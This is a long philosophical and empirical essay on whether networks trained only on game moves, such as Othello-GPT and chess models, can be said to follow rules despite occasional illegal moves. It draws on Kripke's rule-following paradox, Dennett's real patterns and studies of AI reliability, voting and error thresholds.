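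The network treats each number as an angle. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the angles for a and b using the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching identity for sines. Each possible answer c gets a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, and so only when c is the right answer. The network adds up such scores for several values of w, which makes the right answer stand out more clearly. Nanda and his colleagues checked this account against the network's weights and by removing particular frequencies from its calculation.

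The same formula handles every pair of numbers, which explains why the network succeeds on pairs it never saw. Someone who accepts premise 1 has good reason to say that this network learned modular addition, even though its method looks nothing like the one children learn. But a short formula can capture modular addition, and Othello may have no comparable regularity that a network of this kind could use. The colour of a disc can depend on a long chain of earlier flips. A conventional program follows the chain by updating its board up to 60 times in order, whereas Othello-GPT has only eight layers to reach the final position. Its best available method may be a collection of local rules that work in parallel and correct one another.

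## What makes behaviour count as following a rule

Suppose Othello-GPT finds its moves with a collection of local rules. Its behaviour fits the rules of Othello with about one mistake in 10,000 moves, but it also fits some slightly different set of rules with no mistakes, so we need a reason to credit the model with the rules of Othello instead. Philosophers have argued about the general form of this problem since Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein describes a pupil whose teacher has taught him to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that".

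### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is the most widely discussed commentary on these remarks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Kripke presents an argument that he finds in Wittgenstein, without endorsing it. In the argument, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sceptic concludes that she should answer 5 if she wants to keep using the word as she always has.

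Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but it fits all her past answers. The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting two heaps of marbles together. The sceptic can interpret that method in a deviant way too, because her past uses of "count" are as limited as her past uses of "plus".

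A record of legal moves fits more than one set of rules. If a model has made 10,000 legal moves in chess games of ordinary length, its moves fit the rules of chess, but they fit equally well a set of rules in which knights move like bishops from move 300 onwards. A model that sometimes makes illegal moves raises another problem. Under greedy decoding, a model always answers the same sequence with the same move, so we can define a game called quess, in which a move is legal if chess allows it or if this model would play it. If 99% of the model's moves are legal in chess, all of them are legal in quess. Anyone who calls the other 1% mistakes has already assumed that the model is following the rules of chess.

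The strict argument does not need that assumption, since its third premise is only that some of the moves are illegal in chess. But anyone who claims that the network knows the rules and sometimes slips has to explain why the rules it knows are those of chess and not quess.

Deviant rules also occur in practice. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle in which the solver has to extract one copy of a repeating pattern from a grid. OpenAI's o3 proposed deleting the background cells in each row, shifting the rest to the left, finding the shortest stretch whose repetition recreates the row, and trimming every row to the length of the longest such stretch. This rule gives the right output for every demonstration but has nothing to do with the intended idea. Readers can see where it might fail because o3 wrote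 it out, which a network trained on move lists does not do.

### Dispositions to obey and to err

An obvious reply to the sceptic is that what someone means depends on what she would do, including in cases that have not come up. She means plus if she is disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke raises three objections to this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problems of finitude, error and normativity.

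The finitude problem is that most numbers are too large for anyone to add, so nobody has a disposition to answer correctly about them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. The problem largely does not arise for Othello, because a game lasts at most 60 moves and Othello-GPT can take any legal sequence as input, so it has a disposition to respond in every case.

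The error problem is much more serious for a network that is legal 99% of the time. Suppose that Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Her answer seems wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", she means an operation on which 19 + 19 is 28, and she is right. On this view, a network that always moved its pinned knights would be correctly following a rule that lets pinned knights move. Premise 2 of the strict argument, that whoever has learned the rules obeys them, also removes the difference between misapplying a rule and having a different one, because it implies that nobody can break a rule she has learned.

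Kripke argues that a calculator's physical workings alone do not determine what counts as a breakdown. That depends on the program its designer intended it to run. This account works for a conventional chess program, where an illegal move is a bug because the programmer meant it to play chess. But nobody chose the individual parameters of Karvonen's network, and when it makes an illegal move, the computer has still calculated correctly with those parameters.

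The training objective could supply the standard, since training shaped the network. If the network is trained on games between people, the objective penalises it for predicting a legal move, even a good one, that the player didn't choose, so the standard is not legality. If it is trained on random games, it can predict almost nothing except which moves are legal, so legality is more plausibly its standard.

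The normativity problem remains. A disposition is a fact about what someone will do, while what she means by "plus" seems to determine what she ought to answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning is normative in this sense.

### Ideal conditions and other people

One way to defend the dispositional account is to idealise the dispositions. Simon Blackburn compares the adder to a glass, which is disposed to break on a distant star even though nobody could get it there intact. Likewise, we might say that she would give the sum for enormous numbers if her ordinary habits could operate on them. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be the same glass on the star, but a person who could add such numbers would need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen, but we don't conclude that she has the potential to become world champion.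 Similarly, if a network ten times larger would make no illegal moves, that doesn't show that the smaller network is disposed to follow the rules.

Jared Warren's version, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is meant to solve the error problem. On this view, someone means plus if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, which are those where nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. "Stably" means that the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends to zero as she answers more questions. A network with a constant error rate of 1% fails this condition, because its ratio settles at about 1/99. An experienced player who overlooked a pin once in 10,000 moves throughout her life would also fail it, unless every oversight counted as interference.

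The encyclopedia objects that Warren cannot specify normal situations without assuming what the person means. If the person means some quus-like operation, she errs when she gives the sum. Someone who defends a network runs a similar risk if they count every position in which it errs as abnormal. To avoid it, they have to describe what interfered with the network without mentioning legality, for example by saying that the game was longer than any in training.

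Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. He suggests that a community says Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with its own in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his wrong answers are not bizarre. This practice is useful because it helps people know whom they can rely on, for example when buying five apples.

On this view, the percentage of legal moves alone cannot show whether a model has learned the rules. Two networks could both make legal moves 99% of the time, but one might err by overlooking pins and the other by moving rooks diagonally on a nearly empty board. Chess players would be much more willing to say that the first had learned the rules. After training on their largest set of games, Toshniwal and colleagues' model still made errors, but nearly all were of the more forgivable kind.

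Boghossian objects that a community needs standards for when to say that Jones means plus, and that keeping to those standards is itself following a rule. This is a serious objection to an account meant to explain rule-following without presupposing it. It matters less here, because both sides of the dispute about networks accept that people follow the rules of chess, so they can use people's standards to judge a network.

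### Rules plus noise

David Lewis answered the sceptic by appealing to simplicity. Adding is a better candidate for what someone means than quadding, because adding works the same way for numbers of any size, while quadding requires a switch once the numbers are large enough. Kripke objects that we know what we mean without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. That objection has little force against a network trained on moves, because we don't have to account for any self-knowledge on the network's part. Boghossian also objects that nobody has a clear notion of one mathematical function being more natural than another.

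*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a possible measure. Its example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, that shows five black bars on a white background. A computer then changes some of the dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. We could instead give the instruction for drawing the bars and a list of exceptions. If nine dots are wrong, identifying them takes about 70 bits, and the instruction itself is short. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, even if that description has to include exceptions. At 50% noise, the list of exceptions is so long that describing the bars saves nothing.

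Applied to a model whose moves are legal 99% of the time, the measure works as follows. Suppose that the model has a vocabulary of 1,968 moves, as Mészáros and colleagues' network does, and that 30 are legal in a typical position. Without the rules, naming a move takes log₂ 1,968 ≈ 10.9 bits. With the rules, naming a legal move takes only log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, but we have to mark which moves are exceptions. If these are scattered at random, the marking costs

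−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits per move.

| Part of the description | Average cost per move |
|---|---|
| Marking whether the move is legal | 0.08 bits |
| Naming legal moves (99% of moves, at 4.9 bits) | 4.86 bits |
| Naming illegal moves (1% of moves, at 10.9 bits) | 0.11 bits |
| Total | 5.05 bits |

"The rules of chess plus noise" therefore takes almost 6 fewer bits per move. If a program that lists the legal moves takes 40,000 bits to write down, this reduction offsets the program's length after about 170 games of 40 moves. The errors add only about 0.19 bits per move, or 19 bits for each illegal move.

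Quess does no better than this. To specify it without the network, we would have to list the exceptions one at a time, at the same 19 bits each, and the list would not help us predict the next game. The sceptic would gain nothing by inventing a language in which quess has a short name and chess a long one, because a dictionary that defined quess would have to contain the list of exceptions. Dennett makes a similar point about sending a whole picture by calling it "F". A system that can name every possible 900-dot picture needs names of up to 900 bits, so the trick saves nothing.

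The comparison changes if a short rule predicts where the errors fall. Suppose the network moves a pinned knight whenever it has one, which happens in 1% of positions, and otherwise plays only legal moves. Adding this exception to the rules might take 200 bits, but it saves about 0.16 bits per move, because the errors no longer need to be marked and each illegal move is narrowed to the eight squares a knight can reach. After about 31 games, "chess, except that the network always moves pinned knights" is the shorter description. The network then has a deviant rule in the ordinary sense, although its legal-move rate is still 99%.

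Real errors often follow a pattern. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports on networks that learned how actions change the state of small artificial worlds. When a network trained to predict the next state got an unseen transition wrong, 64% of its answers were the correct result of a different action from the same state. This pattern makes the wrong answers easier to specify, but it doesn't help to predict when they will occur. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) predicted both what the wrong answer would be and when it would occur. The study changed one condition in a problem so that the standard method no longer applied, and calculated in advance what a model would answer if it used that method anyway. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly that answer.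 Those answers are better described as following the standard method regardless of the changed condition than as following the right method with random errors.

For chess, the evidence supports the correct rules with random errors more than it supports a deviant rule. Mészáros and colleagues' network made four illegal moves in 1,000 out-of-distribution puzzles, all involving a pinned piece. But 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece, so specifying that the errors occurred only in those puzzles shortens a description of the errors by only about 6 bits in total. Stating that restriction would take more bits than it saves. A rule that allowed pinned pieces to move would also fit the results poorly, unless a player unaware of pins would move the pinned piece as rarely as the network did, in about one such puzzle in 85.

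The network itself is a rival description that predicts every error. A network of 50 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 800 million bits to write down and then reproduces all its own moves with no additional bits. On the figures above, it becomes the shortest description after about four million games. The rules plus noise can therefore be the shortest description only for a limited number of games, however small the error rate.

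Dennett would not regard this as a refutation. He imagines two people who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both can get rich, and Dennett holds that both patterns are then real. He adds that two people could agree exactly about what a machine will do and still disagree about which of its outputs are errors, with no fact to settle who is right. So his account lets us say that the network follows the rules of chess and sometimes errs, but doesn't require others to agree.

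### Conforming, being guided and stating

A planet conforms to the laws of motion, but we would not say that it follows them as a player follows the rules of chess. Conforming requires only that the behaviour fit the rule. The Connect-4 guesser conforms on most turns because most moves are legal, but the rules play no part in its choice of moves.

To be guided by a rule, someone must do what she does because of the rule. Boghossian first describes this as accepting the rule and acting because of that acceptance. But applying a general rule to a particular case seems to require an inference, and inferring is itself a way of following rules, so each inference would require another and she could never act. Crispin Wright concludes from a similar problem that in the most basic cases nothing guides us. Alexander Miller replies that someone with the right training applies the rule without any intermediate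 step, and takes this to be what Wittgenstein meant by obeying a rule blindly.

If Wright or Miller is correct, it would be unfair to require a network to look up a stored statement of the rules before each move, since people don't do this either. Dennett describes a category between planets and systems that consult rules. The principles of aerodynamics explain the shape of a bird's wing, because selection favoured wings that worked, but the bird contains no statement of those principles. The rules of Othello explain Othello-GPT's moves in a similar way. Training favoured parameters that predicted legal moves, and would have favoured different parameters if the games had followed different rules. This explanation holds even if the network uses many heuristics, because Dennett argues that many small processes can produce a clear pattern even though none of them contains it.

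John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) distinguishes two kinds of rule. Regulative rules govern something that people could do anyway, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules make an activity possible, and without the rules of chess nothing would count as checkmate. A constitutive rule settles only whether a particular act counts as a move in the game, so the distinction doesn't help the strict argument, and a player who breaks a rule can still be playing chess. A bishop that jumps over a pawn has not made a chess move, but the player can take it back and make one. On Searle's account, whether the network's output counts as a move also depends on people, since the characters "f1b5" count as a bishop move because the experimenters treat them as one.

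Being able to state a rule is different from being able to follow it. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing truths about it. In one of his examples, a boy learns chess without hearing or reading any rules, by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they reject. According to Ryle, the boy knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one, whereas being able to recite the rules is not enough.

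Ryle's word "normally" allows for mistakes, and the boy in his example resembles a network trained on game records. The main difference is that other players correct the boy when he breaks a rule, while the game records never show anyone rejecting a move. Ryle also thought that intelligence required more than reliable performance. A good clock keeps time, but it does not notice or correct its lapses. By that standard, a network that cannot reconsider its moves is more like the clock than the boy.

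*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reaches a related view from a theory closer to Dennett's. It treats understanding as a compressed model that makes good predictions, which its owner need not be able to put into words. If a skill carries over to unfamiliar cases, that is evidence of compression. People tend to state what they know because they need to teach, assess and justify, but training a network on move lists creates no such need.

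### Stating a concept and misapplying it

General-purpose language models have the opposite profile to Ryle's boy, because they can recite almost any rule. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether they can also use what they recite. A concept, in their framework, is a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and an interpretation is any function f that does such sorting. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if

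any f in F that agrees with f* on S agrees with f* everywhere,

and if no smaller set would do. Exams work because F is small. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades that gave the illusion of a real settlement.

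No actual person has quus in mind, so it lies outside F, and this is why a few sums are enough to test a child. Similarly, someone who plays several games of chess without an illegal move almost certainly has the normal rules in mind, because people seldom get them wrong in ways that several games wouldn't reveal. If networks can have interpretations that people never have, the same number of games is weaker evidence that a network has the normal rules.

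Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). For the concepts it had defined correctly, each model then had to say whether something was an example, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not.

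The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for producing and editing. The classification rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that 1 corresponds to guessing, and the models got about 28% of those questions wrong. According to the note to the results, only the classification figures were scaled, so the models did fail about 40% of the time on the other two tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the results harder to interpret, but it halves all the rates, including the two that were not doubled.

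The post's better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition, but this helped only modestly. Their test of success was also strict. A model had to answer all ten further questions correctly, so one that was right 95% of the time would pass on only about 60% of concepts. They also point to mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but these are selected examples, and testing people in the same way would have been more convincing.

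A separate test avoids the question of whether a definition is enough. Models produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a new conversation whether it was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 about 2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this incoherence, but a model that produces a bad example and later rejects it could equally have made a slip. None of these models is current, and the large gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is a reason not to assume that the result holds for their successors.

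More recent work describes similar failures. In the environmental calculations, a model could correctly label a quantity as the average over a layer and then use it as the flow through the surface. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) reports a model that correctly defined a neutralisation reaction but classified a reaction as one without using the definition. These cases support Ryle's claim that stating a rule and being able to use it are separate abilities, but they are not evidence that a network that has never stated anything has failed to learn the rules.

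### Models that have only seen moves

On several of these accounts, a model trained only on move lists can follow the rules of a game. For Dennett, it does so whenever the rules plus noise describe its play well enough. Under Kripke's community standard, it does so if people would accept its errors as the kind that someone who knows the rules might make. On an account based on idealised dispositions, it does so if the errors disappear under conditions that we can specify independently. On all three accounts, a model with a 1% error rate may or may not be following the rules, depending on where the errors fall. Under simple dispositionalism, the model can also follow a rule, but if it ever makes an illegal move, that rule is not a rule of chess.

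On other accounts, the model does not follow rules, whatever its error rate. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argues that someone follows a rule only if the rule's content helps to cause the behaviour, and that this content must be the sort of thing that could become conscious. He used the argument against Chomsky's unconscious rules of grammar, and it excludes any network that is not conscious. Hannah Ginsborg requires the rule-follower to take her own responses to be appropriate, not just to tend to produce them. Claudine Verheggen argues that thought and language require having communicated with another person about a shared world. Miller requires an intention to keep to the standard, along with training in a human practice. A network that has only continued lists of squares has never communicated in this way, and nothing in its training gives us reason to credit it with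 the attitudes that Ginsborg and Miller require.

These philosophers are mostly explaining meaning and thought, and their conditions would also exclude a conventional chess program that has never made an illegal move. Someone who accepts these conditions can consistently deny that any network trained on move lists follows rules. But she cannot cite the illegal moves as her reason, because she would say the same of a network that made none.

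## How low the error rate should be

Anyone who counts illegal moves as evidence has to decide how many are too many, and that depends on the purpose of the judgment. The purpose may be to say that a model has learned a rule, to decide whether to rely on the model, or to work out unknown rules from its behaviour.

### When a child has learned a grammatical form

Psychologists who study children's speech had to decide how few errors count as having learned a rule long before language models existed. Children make grammatical mistakes for years, and people say a child has learned plurals even if the child still gets some wrong. Brown (1973), in *A First Language*, followed the conversations of three preschool children. According to Conduct Science's guide to speech-language pathology, he ranked 14 grammatical forms, such as the plural -s, by the median age at which the children used each form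 in 90% of the contexts that required it. A later study of 21 other children confirmed the order, according to the same guide.

A required context is a place where an adult would have to use the form. ASHA, the American association for speech and hearing professionals, includes "Book on table" and "Daddy have tools" among its examples of Brown's forms. A child who says "Book on table" has supplied "on" but left out "is" and two articles. In "Daddy have tools", the child has supplied the plural but said "have" where an adult would say "has". Each form's score is the number of times it appeared divided by the number of times it was needed.

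Dividing by all the words a child says would mix up what she knows with what she happens to talk about. Suppose a child says 1,000 words, 20 of which should be plurals, and she leaves off every -s but makes no other mistakes. Then 98% of her words are correct, but on Brown's count she scores 0 out of 20 for plurals.

A legal-move rate has the same fault, because it counts all moves, including those made where a given rule forbids nothing. Brown's method would replace it with a separate rate for each rule, measured only in positions where that rule forbids something. By his 90% standard, Qwen-Plus would fail the Ludo rule against overshooting the finish, which it followed 57% of the time, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning would fail the rule about check on random boards, which it followed about 78% of the time. After random opening moves, GPT-5 responded legally to all 17 checks, but that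 is too few to show a rate above 90%, since a model with a true rate of 84% would get all 17 right about once in 20 tries.

The method does not carry over perfectly, because a child who mentions two dogs must either say the -s or leave it out, whereas a player with a pinned knight can move something else and reveal nothing about whether she knows the rule. Check is closer to a required context, because most moves would leave the king in check. A reasonable standard for having learned a rule is therefore that at least 90% of moves are legal in positions where a player who did not know the rule would do much worse.

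Brown's 90% cutoff let him compare ages, and his ranking does not depend on a child at 89% lacking the form. The later study used two different criteria, and both gave nearly the same order as his. One objection to using 90% for chess is that it is far too lenient. People can still understand a child who drops one -s in ten, but few opponents would tolerate a player who ignored one check in ten. A stricter cutoff such as 99% may suit our expectations of players better, but it would be just as conventional.

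The criterion also ignores overuse. A child who put -s on every noun would score 100% on plurals, and a player who never castled would never break the castling rules. Neither result shows that the learner knows when to use the form or the move. A test of learning should therefore include cases where the rule permits something that the learner might wrongly avoid.

### Relying on a system

The acceptable error rate for a user depends on how much harm an error does and who will catch it. A model must make legal moves about 99.975% of the time to complete 99% of its 40-move games without an illegal move. A casual opponent could accept a much lower rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a far stricter target from American aviation, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It recommends stricter requirements for more autonomous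 systems. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser) that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable on its own.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the verdict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model's predicted chance of success falls to a given level. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

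METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. Two points determine such a curve, so we can extend it to stricter thresholds. The last column shows what the 50% figure would imply if the model made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work.

| Success required | On the fitted curve | With a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
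| 80% | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| 90% | about 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | 4 min |

The 90% and 99% rows are extrapolations, so the seven seconds is not a measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. But the 80% figure is METR's own, and it is less than a third of what a constant error rate would predict.

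Differences between tasks of the same length help to explain the gap. METR reports that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those, even though its average success rate was close to 50%.

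METR has since adopted a larger set of tasks, with 31 that take eight hours or more instead of 14. On this set, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, before a March 2026 correction that affected its measurements. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. METR still has too few tasks to measure 99% success, and the tasks are too short to measure the longest 50% horizons.

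These horizons also reflect an agent's ability to recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that breaks a program can repair it before its work is checked. A legal-move rate usually doesn't reflect this ability, because a move counts as soon as the model proposes it.

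In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers usually retire a benchmark when models reach 90% to 95%, on the assumption that the remaining errors are faults in the questions. The team corrected or removed faulty questions in samples from fifteen benchmarks and set the pass mark at 100%. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions had caused more than half of the apparent errors, but the models still made real errors. When asked which of two events happened second, three models, all from January 2025 or earlier, named the first event more than 85% of the time.

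A legal-move test avoids most of this problem, since a program can work out the right answers. But even a perfect score doesn't show that a model's error rate is zero. The simplest arithmetic test that Vendrow and colleagues used has 150 questions, so a perfect score shows only that the error rate on such questions is probably below 2%.

A rate measured on single steps can also be a poor guide to long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a model can complete

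H = ln s / ln p

steps before its chance of a perfect record falls to s. At p = 99% and s = 50%, that is about 69 steps. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The error rate rose during the task. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the earlier turns of a conversation, the models became less accurate in later turns. This also happened with larger models, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. A chess experiment that stops the game at the first illegal move could not detect this effect. In a separate test, where all the steps were in one turn, GPT-5 completed runs of 2,176 steps correctly at least 80% of the time. At a constant error rate, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, the same as Othello-GPT's rate.

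Rabanser and colleagues tested whether more recent progress had solved the problem. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One involved customer service and the other general tasks such as web research. Reliability, which they measured separately from accuracy, had improved only slightly. One of their measures is consistency, the average over tasks of

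(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores about 0.64 if it makes enough runs. Both succeed 90% of the time, but a user can learn to avoid the first agent's bad task, while the second might fail anywhere.

We can't use any of these thresholds to determine whether a model has learned the rules, because they depend on what the model is used for. The same network, with a legal-move rate of 99.9%, might be good enough for casual games but not for a tournament. The Connect-4 guesser would also be reliable enough for many purposes, even though it has no information about the board.

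### Working out the rules from a model

Someone who had never heard of chess could discover the rules from Karvonen's network only if it were close to complete as well as sound, meaning that it would play almost any legal move and almost no illegal ones. A Connect-4 player that always uses the leftmost open column never makes an illegal move, but someone learning the rules from its games would conclude that players must fill the columns from left to right.

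She would also need errors to be rarer than the positions that reveal the rarest rule, unless she could create such positions herself. If a rule matters once in 10,000 moves and 0.1% of the model's moves are illegal, she would see about ten illegal moves for every position where the rule matters. She could average out random errors by testing the model on many such positions, but this would not remove systematic errors. A model with many random errors could therefore be more useful to her than one with a few systematic errors.

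A concrete standard would require the model to rank every legal move above every illegal one in nearly all positions, including those built to test rare rules, and its remaining errors to follow no pattern. A fair objection is that scientists seldom demand so much. Engineers use Newton's laws even though the laws fail near the speed of light, and someone who recovered all of chess except en passant would have learned a great deal. But engineers know where Newton's laws fail. Without a rulebook, our investigator could not calculate the legal-move rate, let alone tell which of her inferred rules were wrong.

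### Retries and votes

Users can often make a system more reliable without changing the model. The simplest way is to retry after an illegal move, which works well if the attempts are independent. Retrying does not help when the model always fails a task, as GPT-5 did on a third of the tasks.

Voting needs no outside judge of legality. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that had to write out a whole solution themselves had mostly failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues handled each move separately:

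1. A new call to the model contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the position that follows.
2. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collects replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next call.

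If the model is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution.

| Lead required | Each reply 99% accurate | Each reply 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | practically 0 | 35% |
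| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, and solved the puzzle without error. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the system did not have to discover it. The result shows that a model with a persistent error rate can carry out known instructions almost perfectly if the system around it corrects each step.

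The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. In the full run, however, a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. Long replies were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding long or malformed replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

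Voting increases errors when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of the right answer winning to 23%. Requiring a larger lead would lower it further.

Voting could not repair most of the errors in the Othello experiments. Each move in Othello-GPT is a single token, so the winner of a large vote among samples is almost always the model's top prediction, which Li and colleagues already graded. Voting would therefore leave their 0.01% error rate roughly unchanged, unless the experimenter also varied the input, for example by reaching the same position through different orders of moves.

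How much work each vote covers also matters. In experiments with running totals, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. A vote on the final answer cannot stop an early mistake from affecting later steps, whereas Meyerson and colleagues took a vote on each move before it could affect the next.

### Who gets credit for a checker's work

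An external checker is a program that contains the rules. It can reject illegal moves after the model proposes them, or set their probabilities to zero beforehand so that the model can output only legal ones. With the second method, even an untrained network makes legal moves 100% of the time. The combined system obeys the rules, but its perfect record is no evidence that the model has learned them.

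Using a checker to block illegal moves does not show that a model is ignorant of the rules. Many people play chess on websites that block illegal moves, and we do not conclude that they never learned how the pieces move. We can count how often the website blocks a move. For a model, the same count lets us calculate the legal-move rate that the checker hid, provided that the experimenter recorded the model's choices before the checker changed them.

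The repairs also differ in how much outside information about legality they give the model. Taking a vote among the model's own answers adds none, so if voting removes an error, the model already tended to give a legal move in that position, which supports calling the error a slip. Rejecting a move reveals that it is illegal, which may help the model reconsider but may also just let it guess again. Providing a list of legal moves leaves the model with almost nothing to work out.

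We can say that a person who plays legally with a rulebook beside her knows what to do, because she reads the book, understands which rule applies and changes her move. A network whose illegal moves are filtered out does none of this. A model that writes its own legality checker and uses it would be closer to the person. If the checker handled every rule correctly and nobody had supplied it, the model would deserve credit for the rules in the checker, even if its unaided moves were sometimes illegal.

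### A single verdict or a profile

A tester could publish a profile of a model's errors instead of judging whether it has learned the rules. The profile would give its error rate for each rule, its rates in familiar and unfamiliar positions, its failures against an opponent who looks for errors, and its results after a retry. A casual player, a tournament organiser and a scientist could each use the measurements that matter for their purpose. Rabanser and colleagues take this approach with agents. They report twelve measures and leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

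A profile still requires judgement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty. The choice of categories also matters. A tester who groups positions by whether they contain a pin assumes that pins are a natural category for the model, but its errors may depend on something else, such as the distance between two pieces.

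Defenders of the yes-or-no question can say that a profile suits skills but not rules. People play the violin more or less well and never finish learning, but they either know the rule that a bishop moves diagonally or they don't. Someone who thinks that bishops move diagonally except near the edge of the board has a different rule, not most of the right one. On this view, people who have a rule differ only in how reliably they apply it, and an error rate measures only that.

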